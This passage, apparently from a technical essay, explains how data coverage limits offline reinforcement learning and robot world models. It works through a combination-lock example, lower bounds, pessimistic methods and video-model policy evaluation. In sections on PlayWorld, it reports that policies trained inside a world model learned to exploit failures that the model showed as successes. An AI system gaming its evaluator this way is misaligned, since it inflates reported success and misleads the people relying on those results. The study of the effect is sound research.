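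They do not consider this a clean test. Noise could push the arm back to an earlier stage of the task while the automated expert carried on with the next one. This made the demonstrations more ambiguous, which may have favoured policies that carry out longer sequences of actions. Noise also put these policies at a disadvantage, because they relied more on the later actions in each recorded sequence. Those actions responded to noisy movements, so they did not quite match the clean actions before them. Zhang and colleagues' theory also does not cover the experiment, because it assumes an expert that responds only to the current state, and this expert had memory. The result is therefore weak evidence against noise as a remedy for drift, especially as noise improved success in some settings.

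A test with human-guided corrections, similar to DAgger, gave a similar result. The researchers identified when each failed attempt went wrong and had the automated expert finish the task from that point. Three rounds of 40 corrections each slightly favoured shorter stretches for the expert without memory and made no noticeable difference for the one with memory. The corrections mostly fixed missed insertions and screwing errors. The policy still repeated alignment movements because the expert's corrections still depended on memory. One person annotated 1,500 failed episodes for the full experiment.

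Giving the policy a longer view of the past worked better. Zeng and colleagues tested this on two physical tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a small bag:

| Frames the policy sees | Actions between observations | Success with pill | Success with paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% | 80% |
| 8 | 2 | 90% | 85% |
| 8 | 8 | 60% | 55% |

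Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the difference between 75% and 90% could be due to chance. But the pattern is the same in both tasks, and the simulations support it. In the table-leg simulation with 1,000 demonstrations, the best policy with a long view and frequent observations succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best policy that saw two frames. But on the physical tasks, policies that saw 12 frames and observed every two actions succeeded only 75% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the extra data that longer inputs require.

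## A combination lock that no data plan fixed in advance can open

A team can plan noisy demonstrations in advance, but in some worlds no plan with a practical amount of data works unless someone revises it as the data come in. The simplest such world is a combination lock.

The lock has 20 steps, each with a left and a right button. One sequence of 20 presses opens it. A wrong press ends the attempt, and the record shows the step where it ended. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, so someone who presses at random opens the lock about once in a million attempts. A record of 100,000 random attempts has about a 9% chance of containing the full sequence.

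A learner that chooses each attempt based on the last one needs at most 21 attempts to open the lock. Suppose it presses left every time and the attempt ends at step 3. The first two presses must be left and the third right, so the next attempt starts with left, left, right. Each failure settles at least one of the 20 steps, so there can be at most 20 failures. On average there are 10, because half of the guesses are right.

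The random record still reveals the early part of the combination. Half of the attempts get past the first step, a quarter get past the second, and the share keeps halving, so 100,000 attempts usually reveal the first 17 or 18 presses. A learner that used these and guessed the rest would open the lock on its first try about a third of the time. If the lock had 40 steps, a random record of the same size would leave more than 20 presses to guess, and the learner would have almost no chance of getting them all right, while the learner that adapts would need at most 41 attempts to open the lock.

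The two learners differ because a press at step 18 provides information only if the first 17 presses were right, and nobody knows those 17 before seeing the results of earlier attempts. Which behaviour is informative therefore depends on what the earlier data showed. A plan fixed in advance has to allow for every possibility. To be certain of revealing the code of the 20-step lock, it needs 524,288 attempts, one for each way of pressing the first 19 buttons. (The last press can be wrong, because a failure there gives away the answer.)

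Adapting helps only because the learner can see where an attempt failed. If every attempt ran to 20 presses and the record showed only whether the lock had opened, a failed attempt would rule out just one sequence, and adapting would hardly help. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves an exponential lower bound for offline learning in a similar setting, even though its random data contain both actions equally often at every step.

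The lock is also hard because every attempt has to start at step 1. In a simulator that could start at any step, a plan of 20 single presses, one per step, would reveal the whole code.

### The lock as a theorem

Combination locks have served as a hard case for reinforcement learning since at least 1991. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, used one to work out the price of a fixed plan. In their setting, someone chooses a data-collecting policy without knowing the world, and the policy never changes. For a world with S situations, A actions and H steps per episode, the number of episodes needed in the worst case is at least proportional to

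A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

where ε is how far the learned policy may fall short of the best one. The lock has 21 situations (20 steps and a failed state), so the exponent is 20 and the top of the fraction is 2²⁰. Because the exponent is the smaller of two numbers, offline learning stays feasible if episodes are short or there are few situations. The bound holds even for the best data-collecting policy, which is to choose uniformly at random. A simple method that estimates the world's responses from such data comes close to matching it.

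Xiao and colleagues prove that even when a player starts with a good policy, halving its shortfall from the best possible result can take exponentially many episodes. Suppose the player can either take a sure prize of 0.9 or try the lock for a prize of 1. A policy that always takes the sure prize is within 0.1 of the best possible result, but the data it collects contain nothing about the lock.

### Judging a new policy from old attempts

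Off-policy evaluation uses data collected by one policy to estimate how well another would do. Importance sampling does this by reweighting the data by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. It can work when the policies differ only slightly, but it fails on the lock.

Suppose the new policy always presses the correct sequence, so its true success rate is 1. Random pressing produces that sequence with probability 1/2²⁰, so an attempt with that sequence gets a weight of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Every other attempt gets a weight of zero, because the new policy would never make it.

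With 100,000 random attempts, the estimate is exactly zero about 91% of the time. If the record contains one success, the estimate is 1,048,576 / 100,000, or about 10.5, for a success rate that cannot exceed 1. The average over many such records is correct, but no single record produces an estimate near 1. The standard deviation of the estimate is about 3.2, and reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 105 million attempts. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of attempts. This changes the 10.5 to 1, but in the 91% of cases with no success the estimate is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero.

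Smaller policy changes are manageable over a few steps. Suppose a game always runs to its full length, and the old policy presses left half the time while the new one does so 60% of the time. The average squared weight then grows by 4% per step, from 1 to about 2.2 after 20 steps and about 2,550 after 200. As a rule of thumb, the average squared weight is the number of old attempts needed to provide as much information as one new attempt.

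Xiao and colleagues report that other researchers named this problem the "curse of horizon". It comes from weighting whole sequences. If the data contain many examples of each action in each situation, a learner can instead estimate what happens after each step and chain the estimates together, even if the full sequence never appears in the data.

### Coverage as a ratio

That requires a definition of coverage for single steps. Let d_h(s, a) be the probability that a policy is in situation s and takes action a at step h. *Single-policy concentrability*, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines it, compares this probability under the best policy with the same probability under the data-collecting policy:

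C = the largest value of d_h(s, a) under the best policy / d_h(s, a) under the data-collecting policy

The maximum runs over all steps, situations and actions. C is 1 if the two policies behave identically, and infinite if the best policy ever does something the data-collecting policy never does.

On the lock, the best policy always reaches step h and makes the right press there, while random pressing does so with probability 1/2ʰ. The ratio of these two probabilities is largest at the last step, so C = 1,048,576. Random pressing meets the basic requirement that every action have a positive probability, but its coverage is still hopeless in practice.

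For worlds small enough to store in a table, C largely determines how much data a learner needs. The economics survey cites a 2021 result by Rashidinejad and colleagues showing that a number of samples proportional to S × H² × C / ε² is enough. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a worst-case lower bound that also depends on C, and shows that existing methods match it up to logarithmic factors. The survey adds that if C is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that collected the data. This can only be true in the worst case, because data that misses the best policy may still cover another policy better than the one that collected it.

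A similar limit applies to language models that learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound for every purely offline method that uses answers sampled from the starting model. The bound depends on how well the starting model's answers cover the answers that the trained model is meant to give.

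### When a learner has to generalise

Where a table would be too large, a learner can describe each situation and action by a list of d numbers, called features, and generalise from those. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, asked whether good features could make up for poor coverage. They made two generous assumptions:

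- For every policy, the true value of each action is exactly a weighted sum of its features.
- The data cover the features as evenly as possible. In technical terms, the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix is 1/d at every step, the highest value it can have.

Ordinary least squares would then need only a modest amount of data with a single step, but with H steps, every method needs at least on the order of (d/2)ᴴ samples to estimate a policy's value within a constant error with 90% probability.

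For example, with d = 8 and H = 20, each step has four ordinary situations, which appear in the data, and a special one, which doesn't. The special situation's features are half the sum of the four ordinary ones' features, so its value is twice that of an ordinary situation. One of the two actions leads from any ordinary situation to the special one at the next step. A learner working backwards from the end therefore doubles its error at every step.

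At the last step, an ordinary situation gives a reward of +1 or −1 with almost equal probability. The average reward is either zero or 1/2²⁰, about one millionth, so after 20 doublings the value at the start is either 0 or 1. The learner needs on the order of 4²⁰, or 1.1 trillion, samples to tell the two cases apart.

The theorem shows that data can cover the features and still be inadequate if they leave out the special situations. Recording those situations would solve the problem, so the theorem doesn't show that every data plan fails. Wang and colleagues also describe two conditions under which a standard method succeeds. One is that the data closely resemble what the evaluated policy would produce. The other is that the features are rich enough for each backward step of the calculation to produce another exact weighted sum.

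Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, lets the planner choose the best possible data, knowing every world that might turn up but not which one it will be. For each chosen situation and action, the learner then sees the exact reward and the exact probabilities of what comes next, as if it had infinite data there. The value of the best policy is again a weighted sum of d known features, but episodes have no fixed end, and each reward counts γ times as much as the one before. Even with such data, a fixed plan needs roughly (1/(1 − γ))ᵈ observations for some families of worlds.

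In the hard family, a safe action is worth 1/2. The other actions are points in a d-dimensional ball and are worth nothing except in a tiny region around a hidden direction. Depending on the world, actions in that region may be worth up to 1 in total or nothing. The probability that an episode continues after an action shows how closely the action points in the hidden direction.

An online learner can locate the region with d actions and then try one inside it. A fixed plan may include the same d actions, so an offline learner can also locate the region. But unless the plan is enormous, it misses some possible region, and the offline learner cannot find out whether actions there are rewarded. With d = 20 and γ = 0.99, Zanette's formula gives more than 75 billion observations for a fixed plan, compared with 21 policies for the online learner.

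This gap depends on episodes having no fixed end. Zanette notes that if episodes last H steps and observations are exact, dH well-chosen observations are enough. Xiao and colleagues built on Zanette's work, and their result requires neither features nor endless episodes, but it assumes that the data plan cannot start episodes from arbitrary states.

Later work has looked for the weakest conditions that suffice. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) considers a learner that must choose among four candidate value functions, one of them correct. The data cover the best policy well (C is at most 2), and applying a backward step of the calculation to any candidate gives another candidate. The number of samples needed can still grow with the square root of the number of situations or with the inverse square of the gap between the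 best action and its rivals, whichever is smaller. This growth is far slower than exponential, but it means that good coverage of the best policy isn't always enough when the learner relies on a limited set of candidate functions, even if the set includes the correct one.

### Collecting data for any later goal

A fixed record can serve many purposes if it was collected adaptively. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) split learning into two phases. The agent first explores a finite world without being told the goal. It then receives a goal, given as a reward for each situation and action, and has to find a good policy from its record alone.

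Their method works as follows:

1. For each situation and step, the agent invents a reward for being in that situation at that step, and uses an existing online algorithm to learn policies that get there.
2. It replays these policies, chosen at random, and takes a random action at the situation each was trained to reach.
3. It uses the resulting record to estimate how the world responds to each action.
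4. When a goal arrives, it plans a policy for that goal with these estimates.

The method can ignore any situations that are almost impossible to reach under every policy, because they hardly affect any policy's result. For all the others, Jin and colleagues prove that no policy visits a situation and takes a given action there more than 2SAH times as often as that combination appears in the final record. On the lock, this limit is 1,680, while the ratio for random pressing is 1,048,576.

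Exploration takes on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, plus a smaller term. The same data can then be used for any number of goals, even if someone chooses each new goal after seeing the earlier results. For the 20-step lock, the formula gives about 3 billion episodes before the division by ε², so trying every sequence would take fewer episodes. On longer locks, the method takes fewer. With 100 steps, the same calculation gives about 2 × 10¹⁴ episodes, compared with about 10³⁰ sequences. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reviews later algorithms that reduced the dependence on H.

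Jin and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the order S²AH²/ε². Learning a policy for one known goal takes about SAH²/ε², so preparing for every possible goal takes about S times as much data. This may be worthwhile in a world with a few hundred situations, but a robot with a camera faces so many that the guarantee is useless unless the robot can treat most of them as alike.

### How many rounds of collection

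The learner with 21 attempts revises its plan after every one. Huang, Chen and colleagues point out in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that this may be impractical when each new policy has to pass safety tests or needs hardware changes. Running one policy many times can be much easier than replacing it, so they count deployments, each of which collects a large batch of data under a plan that stays fixed until the batch is complete.

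A planner can open the lock in fewer batches by making more attempts in each. To settle the next k presses in one batch, it needs 2ᵏ⁻¹ attempts. Each attempt starts with the presses already known, and together the attempts cover every combination of the next k − 1. After the last batch, one more attempt opens the lock.

| Attempts per batch | Presses settled per batch | Batches | Total attempts |
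|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 16 | 5 | 4 | 64 |
| 512 | 10 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 524,288 | 20 | 1 | 524,288 |

A single revision reduces the total from 524,288 attempts to 1,024. After that, further revisions save much less.

Huang and colleagues prove that a similar pattern holds in a broad class of worlds, called linear MDPs, in which d known features determine both the rewards and the probabilities of what happens next. If each deployment collects N episodes, the number of deployments in the worst case is at least proportional to

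H / log_d(NH)

with the logarithm rounded up. Each deployment moves an "information boundary" forward by only a few steps, because the agent can't plan how to explore beyond the boundary until it knows how to reach it. If N could grow exponentially with H, one deployment would be enough, but the definition excludes this as impractical. If every deployed policy must also be deterministic, always taking the same action in the same circumstances, the number of deployments rises to the order of dH. Huang and colleagues give algorithms that come close to both bounds.

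Their medical example has the same structure as the lock. If the first stage of a treatment fails, patients may drop out, leaving little data about the second stage. In the video game Breakout, an agent can't observe a nearly empty wall until it has learned to knock out most of the bricks.

A learner needs fewer batches of data when its decisions don't affect the situations it faces later, as in choosing which of several advertisements to show. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reports that the learner can keep its losses near the best achievable rate with a number of batches proportional to log log T, where T is the number of decisions. For a million decisions, log log T is less than 5. For identifying the best option in as few trials as possible, *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (2025) proves a lower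 bound on the number of batches and gives an algorithm that nearly matches it.

### Penalising actions that the data do not support

When a learner can't collect more data, the standard advice is to be pessimistic. Online learners often do the opposite by adding a bonus to the estimated value of actions they have rarely tried, which encourages them to explore those actions. An offline learner can't explore them, so the bonus would only lead it to rely on its least reliable estimates. Overrating such actions ruined the passive Atari agent's play.

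Pessimistic value iteration, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes to Jin, Yang and Wang, subtracts a penalty instead:

estimated value of action a in situation s = estimated reward + estimated value of what follows − Γ(s, a)

The penalty Γ is smaller for actions with more examples in the record. Suppose Γ is 1/√n for an action with n examples. Action A's results average 0.60 over 10,000 examples, and action B's average 0.80 over 4.

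| | Average result | Size of penalty or bonus | Pessimistic value | Optimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Action B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.30 |

A pessimistic algorithm chooses A, while an optimistic one tries B and soon lowers its estimate of B's value if B turns out to be poor. Conservative Q-Learning, a well-known method for neural networks, is also pessimistic.

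Pessimistic methods need less data coverage than ordinary offline methods. An ordinary method needs good coverage of every policy it might choose, because a single chance overestimate can make it choose a bad one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a pessimistic method can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover the others poorly. The learned policy falls short of the well-covered policy by no more than the uncertainty about the actions the well-covered policy takes. This guarantee requires penalties at least as large as the real errors.

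The guarantee doesn't cover anything missing from the record. If a player can take a sure prize of 0.9 or try the lock for 1, and the record contains only the sure prize, a pessimistic learner will take the sure prize forever. This is sensible given the record, but it misses the better prize, and the learner's own behaviour would never reveal the mistake. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly recorded actions even when their true value may be high.

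Xiao and colleagues don't expect pessimism to have a major advantage over the simple method in the worst case. They also argue that the field's benchmarks make pessimistic methods look better than they are, because most promising results come from data collected by a slightly noisy version of a near-optimal policy. Such data cover the best policy well, which is what pessimism needs. They call this way of collecting data unrealistic. That seems too strong for robotics, where skilled operators record most demonstrations, but it is a fair objection where existing behaviour is mediocre or nobody has yet found a good strategy.

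A pessimistic learner also makes poor use of data that nearly reveal the combination. After 100,000 random attempts at the lock, the learner usually knows the first 17 or 18 presses. It still prefers the sure prize, if that is available, because it has no data on the remaining presses. A learner that can try the lock again needs at most three or four more attempts to open it.

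## A robot world model built to judge policies that do not yet exist

A world model that judges other policies has to predict the result of whatever each policy does, so it can't avoid actions that its data barely covers, as a pessimistic learner can.

Robot teams want such a model because real tests are slow. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, give the example of a robot policy for which 2,500 test attempts took 100 hours of human work. Every new version of a policy needs new tests. A video world model offers a way to run them without a robot:

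1. The model receives a camera image of a real starting scene.
2. The policy chooses a short sequence of actions from that image.
3. The model generates a video of what those actions would do.
4. The policy treats the end of the video as its new view of the scene and chooses again, until the attempt is over.

A person or a program then marks the video as a success or a failure. The share of successes over many attempts is the policy's predicted success rate.

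This is a closed-loop test, so one wrong prediction can change every later step. Suppose the gripper closes a centimetre short of a cup, but the model generates an image of the cup between the fingers. The policy then lifts, the model generates an image of the cup in the air, and the failed attempt counts as a success.

Coverage is again difficult because the team records its data before it has the policies it will judge, and much of the difference between good and bad policies appears during slips and near misses.

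### Letting the robot play

Most video models for robot arms train on mostly successful demonstrations. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tested how such models handle other behaviour by feeding them the actions from real attempts, including failed ones, and comparing the generated videos with the real ones. The most common error was "hallucinated success", in which the video showed the robot completing a task it had actually failed.

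Their remedy was to let a robot play with objects unsupervised, using the same type of arm as DROID. The system has three parts:

- **A task proposer.** A vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images, receives a picture of the table and writes a short instruction, such as putting the carrot in the white bowl.
- **A task executor.** A policy called π0.5-DROID turns camera images and the instruction into arm movements. It usually manages ordinary commands, but unusual wording can change its behaviour a lot. This would normally be a weakness, but here it adds variety, so the proposer deliberately varies its verbs and nouns.
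- **Resets and limits.** If an object leaves a taped square on the table, the proposer tells the executor to move it back to the centre. Limits on the joints and the workspace prevent violent movements.

The robot could play for up to eight hours without supervision, including overnight. People only checked on it and reset the scene occasionally.

Yin and colleagues also considered choosing the actions about which the world model was most uncertain, much like the method Bateman and colleagues tested in simulation. Yin's team found this hard to run reliably on a real robot. They would have to keep updating the model during collection, and the changing uncertainty estimates would make the robot's behaviour harder to monitor. Play is simpler, but it records many near-identical movements.

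### Six hours of each kind of data

To compare sources of data, Yin and colleagues collected six hours each of human demonstrations, human play (in which operators moved the objects around freely) and robot play. They used each dataset to fine-tune the same video model, already trained on DROID. The objects included a bowl, a carrot, a toy polar bear, two blocks and a towel.

In the first, open-loop test, each model received the recorded actions from 533 clips, most of them produced by various robot policies, and generated the resulting video. The scores below measure the visual difference between the generated and real videos, so lower is better. The last two columns use a larger set of 30 hours of robot play.

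| Event in the clip | Human demonstrations, 6 h | Human play, 6 h | Robot play, 6 h | Robot play, 30 h | Robot play, 30 h, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.082 | 0.071 | 0.070 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.066 |
| Slide | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.071 |
| Slip | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.078 | 0.072 | 0.070 |
| Deformation | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.093 |
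| Collision | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.072 |

With six hours of data, replacing human demonstrations with robot play reduced the score by about 2% for successes and 18% for missed grasps. We would expect this if demonstrations cover successes well and failures poorly.

Increasing the play data from 6 to 30 hours helped most with predicting successes, but made predictions of collisions slightly worse. Most of the extra play presumably repeated common movements. In the last column, training began with clips that resembled successful demonstrations and gradually shifted towards more unusual ones. This eliminated the decline in collision predictions, so the order of the training data mattered as well as the amount.

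### Predicting the success of 18 policies

The closed-loop test is closer to the intended use. Yin and colleagues trained 18 policies on human demonstrations of varying quantity and quality, some from scratch and others starting from π0, a general robot policy. They ran each policy 20 times on the real robot and 50 times in each world model. None of the 18 had collected the play data.

The Pearson correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.877 for the model trained on robot play. A correlation of 1 means the predicted and real rates lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The models trained on human data did worse because they reproduced only a narrow range of failures.

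Training on human play worked worst of all and often led to blurry videos, even though it had beaten training on human demonstrations on every type of failure in the open-loop test. Yin and colleagues suggest that varied data can hurt when it doesn't resemble what policies do. A person playing with a carrot may move it in ways that no policy would, and those hours of data add little coverage of the policies under test. A better score on recorded clips therefore doesn't guarantee that a world model will evaluate policies more accurately.

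The abstract claims improvements of "up to 40%" over human-collected data in predicting failures and evaluating policies. The text doesn't state which measure improved by 40%, so the correlation is the more useful result.

### Training a policy inside the model

Yin and colleagues also used the world model to improve policies trained on only 5 to 10 demonstrations, running reinforcement learning entirely inside the model. They then tested each saved version on the real robot with 20 attempts. The policies became better at handling unfamiliar starting positions and learned to recover from some mistakes, for example by scooping up an object.

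In an experiment on two tasks, the reported gain in real-world success rate was up to 65%. One passage compares the improved policy with the policy before this training, and another compares it with a policy trained inside the baseline video model. Neither passage makes clear whether 65% means percentage points or a relative increase.

Policies trained inside the demonstration-based model improved less, and their training became unstable as they learned to exploit failures that the model showed as successes. Some of these policies still worked well on the real robot. Yin and colleagues suggest that the policies had also learned useful behaviour, and that the situations in which they exploited the model may never have come up in reality.

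Policies could also exploit the model trained on play. When training went on too long, they could keep improving inside the model while getting worse on the real robot.

### Adding known noise to play

Play exposes the model to more kinds of events, but the model's predictions may still depend too little on the robot's action. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) describes video models that generate nearly the same convincing outcome for two slightly different movements, even when one would grasp a cube and the other would push it away. Its remedy, AFFECT, adds known noise to the robot's play and trains the model to reproduce the effects of that noise.

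The researchers first trained a play policy on about 100 minutes of people moving objects freely by remote control. They then ran the policy, added random noise to each joint command, and logged the noise separately. Like the balancing robot's probe, the noise did not depend on the scene. It changed smoothly over several steps, because separate jolts would largely cancel out and only make the arm shake. They added no noise to the gripper, because doing so would have caused failures that no policy produces.

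They collected five hours of this play on an arm set up as in DROID, five hours on the two-armed ALOHA-2, and ten hours in a simulator. They kept the failed grasps and collisions, and intervened only when objects left the workspace or the scene became too disordered for the policy to continue.

### Matching how outcomes vary

AFFECT measures the effect of a push by comparing many short clips, each 1.2 seconds long on the DROID arm. A real robot can't repeat the same moment with and without the push, because nobody can put every object back in exactly the same place. The comparison tests whether, and by how much, the cup ended up further right than usual when the noise pushed the arm further right than usual. The generated videos should show the same relationship as the real ones.

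The extra training loss is

loss = Σᵢⱼ ( average of gᵢ × [fⱼ(real video) − fⱼ(generated video)] / sᵢⱼ )²

Here gᵢ is a measure of the noise in a clip, such as the total push on one joint, minus that measure's expected value. fⱼ is a simple measurement of the video, such as how much one part of its compressed form changes. The fixed number sᵢⱼ keeps pairs with large values from dominating the sum. Because gᵢ averages zero, the average of gᵢ times fⱼ is their covariance, which measures how strongly the two vary together. The loss is zero when every such covariance is the same in the real and generated videos. Training adds this loss to the ordinary video-prediction loss.

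Suppose the noise pushes an arm by +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a real cup moves 2 cm in the direction of the push. The average product of push and movement is then 2. If the cup never moves in the generated videos, their average is 0, and the squared difference is 4. If the generated cup moves 4 cm, the squared difference is also 4, so exaggerating the movement brings no advantage. If it moves 2 cm the wrong way, the average is −2 and the squared difference is 16. Comparing only average positions would miss this last error, because the cup still moves left half the time and right half the time.

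An error that depends only on the scene, such as a slightly dark picture, cancels out, but some errors that matter can cancel too. The method averages over scenes before squaring, so a model that exaggerates the effect of a push in some scenes and underestimates it in others can still have a low loss. The DROID version uses 864 pairs of noise and video measurements, but it can't correct a response that none of them detects. If a measurement mostly tracks the arm, the model will mostly learn about the arm from it, even though the attempt's success depends on the cup.

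The play policy also used several cameras, while each training clip came from only one. Its commands could therefore contain evidence about things outside the model's view, as the expert's choice of box did in the prize game. The ordinary video loss rewards the model for using this evidence, but the noise contains no such evidence. *Learning What Actions Change* acknowledges that the two losses can therefore favour different predictions. The effect of the noise is arguably the better guide for judging a new policy, which may choose its commands for other reasons.

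### How much the extra loss helped

The researchers added AFFECT to two existing video models, DreamDojo and Cosmos3, and measured the correlation between predicted and real success rates:

| Robot | Video model | Correlation without AFFECT | Correlation with AFFECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID arm | DreamDojo | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| DROID arm | Cosmos3 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| ALOHA-2 | Cosmos3 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
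| ALOHA-2 | DreamDojo | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Simulated arm | DreamDojo | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Simulated arm | Cosmos3 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

The models in both columns trained on the same noisy play. With informative data alone, the correlation stayed below 0.5 in every case, and the models did better when the loss made them account for the noise. Play is therefore not always enough, because a model can have data with good coverage and still learn too little from it. These correlations can't be compared directly with the 0.877 from Yin and colleagues, who used different tasks, policies and amounts of data.

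The tests were small, with "12 episodes per 4 checkpoints across 2 tasks" for each robot. If this means eight pairs of success rates, a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.79 runs from about 0.19 to 0.96. The improvement across all six rows is stronger evidence than any single figure, although the two video models judged the same policies on each robot.

A further check with Cosmos3 shuffled the noise measurements among episodes so that they no longer matched the videos. Training with the shuffled measurements produced worse videos than ordinary training, while training with correctly matched measurements produced better ones. The loss therefore depends on the real link between noise and outcome. The check measured only video quality, so it doesn't show how shuffling would affect policy evaluation.

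The researchers also used the models to choose actions. Five saved versions of a policy each proposed a movement, the world model generated a video of each proposal, and a separate program scored the videos. The robot carried out the highest-scoring movement and then repeated the process. On five simulated pick-and-place tasks, the robot succeeded in 46.7% of attempts when it chose among the proposals at random, 60.0% with ordinary DreamDojo, and 68.3% with AFFECT, a gain of 8.3 percentage points over ordinary DreamDojo. These rates are consistent with 28, 36 and 41 successes in 60 attempts, in which case AFFECT added five successes. On ALOHA-2, which had to open a bin and throw away two objects, the average gain was 8.4 points.

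### Optimism about contact

Even world models built to judge policies tend to overestimate how often those policies succeed. Ma and colleagues trained GigaWorld-1 for this purpose on nearly 13,000 hours of video, including robot recordings, people's hands at work and general footage of physical events. They compared its predicted success rates with real ones on four tasks, such as folding a paper box and pouring fries into a container. Models they tested from a public competition often overestimated success because their videos looked plausible even when the policy had acted badly. GigaWorld-1 came closer to the real rates, but Ma and colleagues still list underestimating failures that depend on contact as a problem for future work.

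The world model's headline improvement of 14.9% is its relative gain over a general video model, from 0.595 to 0.683, in the average of six video scores. These include image quality, visual appeal and how well the arm follows its intended path. None of the six measures whether predicted success rates match real ones.

Video scores can even favour the wrong model. People rated thousands of complete simulated attempts from the competition, mainly on whether each ended the same way as the real one. Models with steadier backgrounds tended to get lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.45. One reason is that a model can keep the background perfectly steady by ignoring the actions and generating a still picture. Scores from a vision-language model that judged the physics of contact barely correlated with the ratings (−0.11).

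How closely a generated robot arm follows the real path depends heavily on how the video model receives the robot's actions. Ma and colleagues tested several methods on one model. Without any actions, it scored 0.158. Supplying them through cross-attention, a common way of combining different inputs, raised the score only to 0.162, while drawing the planned hand positions and camera movements as maps aligned with the image raised it to 0.353. But a model can generate the arm's movement correctly and still get the result for the object wrong. *MiraBench*, the test suite that included the milk carton, checks that result more directly by pairing actions that succeed with actions that fail from the same scene.

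### Why a good ranking can hide a wrong success rate

A model can overestimate every policy's success rate and still have predictions that correlate perfectly with the actual rates. The correlation is unaffected if every prediction is too high by the same amount, or if the predicted differences between policies shrink in proportion.

Suppose a model gets every success right but shows half of all failures as successes. The table below lists three policies that a team used to check the model (A, B and C) and a new one (D).

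| Policy | Real success rate | Share of failures shown as successes | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| D | 30% | 90% | 93% |

For A, B and C, the correlation is exactly 1. A team that only wants the best of the three will correctly choose C. But a team that needs a success rate of at least 75% will wrongly accept C, which really succeeds only 60% of the time. If the team knows the real rates of all three, it can correct the error by fitting a line through the three points.

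Adding policy D makes both the ranking and the correction wrong. D fails in a way that the model handles especially badly, perhaps by nudging objects just before the gripper closes, so 90% of its failures look like successes. The model ranks D first, although it is really third, and the correlation falls from 1 to about 0.31. The team could not have predicted this from the results for A, B and C, because none of those policies failed in that way.

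### What known policies show about a new one

The correlation of 0.877 is strong evidence about the kinds of policies Yin and colleagues tested. With 18 policies, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.95. Chance also tends to lower the correlation, because 20 real attempts give only a rough estimate of a policy's success rate. If the true rates averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, even a perfect model would average a correlation of about 0.91 with these numbers of attempts.

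How well the result extends to a new policy depends on how that policy differs from those 18, which all learned from human demonstrations in the same laboratory. As Yin and colleagues added more varied objects to the play data, predictions for objects outside the training set improved steadily, with the largest gain from the first third of the added objects. They did not run a similar test for policies that fail in new ways.

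The other two studies leave more doubt about whether their models can judge unfamiliar policies. For AFFECT, the play policy on the real robots combined GR00T N1.5, a general robot policy, with a training method called FLARE. The tested policies were GR00T N1.5, FLARE and a third called DUST, so at least some of them closely resembled the policy that had collected the data. Ma and colleagues kept their benchmark's test attempts out of the training data, but they don't describe a rule excluding other data from the policies that made those attempts. A model may do well on new attempts by a familiar policy but badly on a policy that behaves differently.

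A policy trained inside the world model is especially hard to judge. Like the offline agents that Chen and colleagues studied, it may have come to rely on the model's mistakes, so it is more likely than an ordinary policy to resemble policy D. Choosing the best of many candidates by predicted success carries a similar but smaller risk. A correlation measured on policies that never trained against the model is weak evidence that its predictions are reliable in either case.

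A few real attempts can expose the model's worst errors. If a team ran policy D 20 times on a real robot, it would probably succeed about 6 times, while the model predicts 19 successes. Smaller errors are harder to find because the success rate over 20 attempts typically varies by about 10 percentage points by chance. For policies that train inside the model, Yin and colleagues recommend using real attempts to decide when to stop training.

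## Robots that learn from their own attempts

A team that tests a policy on real robots can also use those attempts to train the next version, because they show the results of the policy's own actions. The team can then release the retrained policy, record its successes and failures, and retrain it again. Unlike DAgger, this doesn't require an expert to label every situation, as long as the team can tell whether an attempt succeeded.

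*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) describes an early large-scale example, in which seven robot arms learned to pick objects out of bins. After each attempt, the arm dropped whatever it was holding back into the bin, and a program compared camera images from before and after the drop. If the images differed enough, the attempt counted as a success. Nobody had to label the attempts, so the arms could work unattended at night and on weekends.

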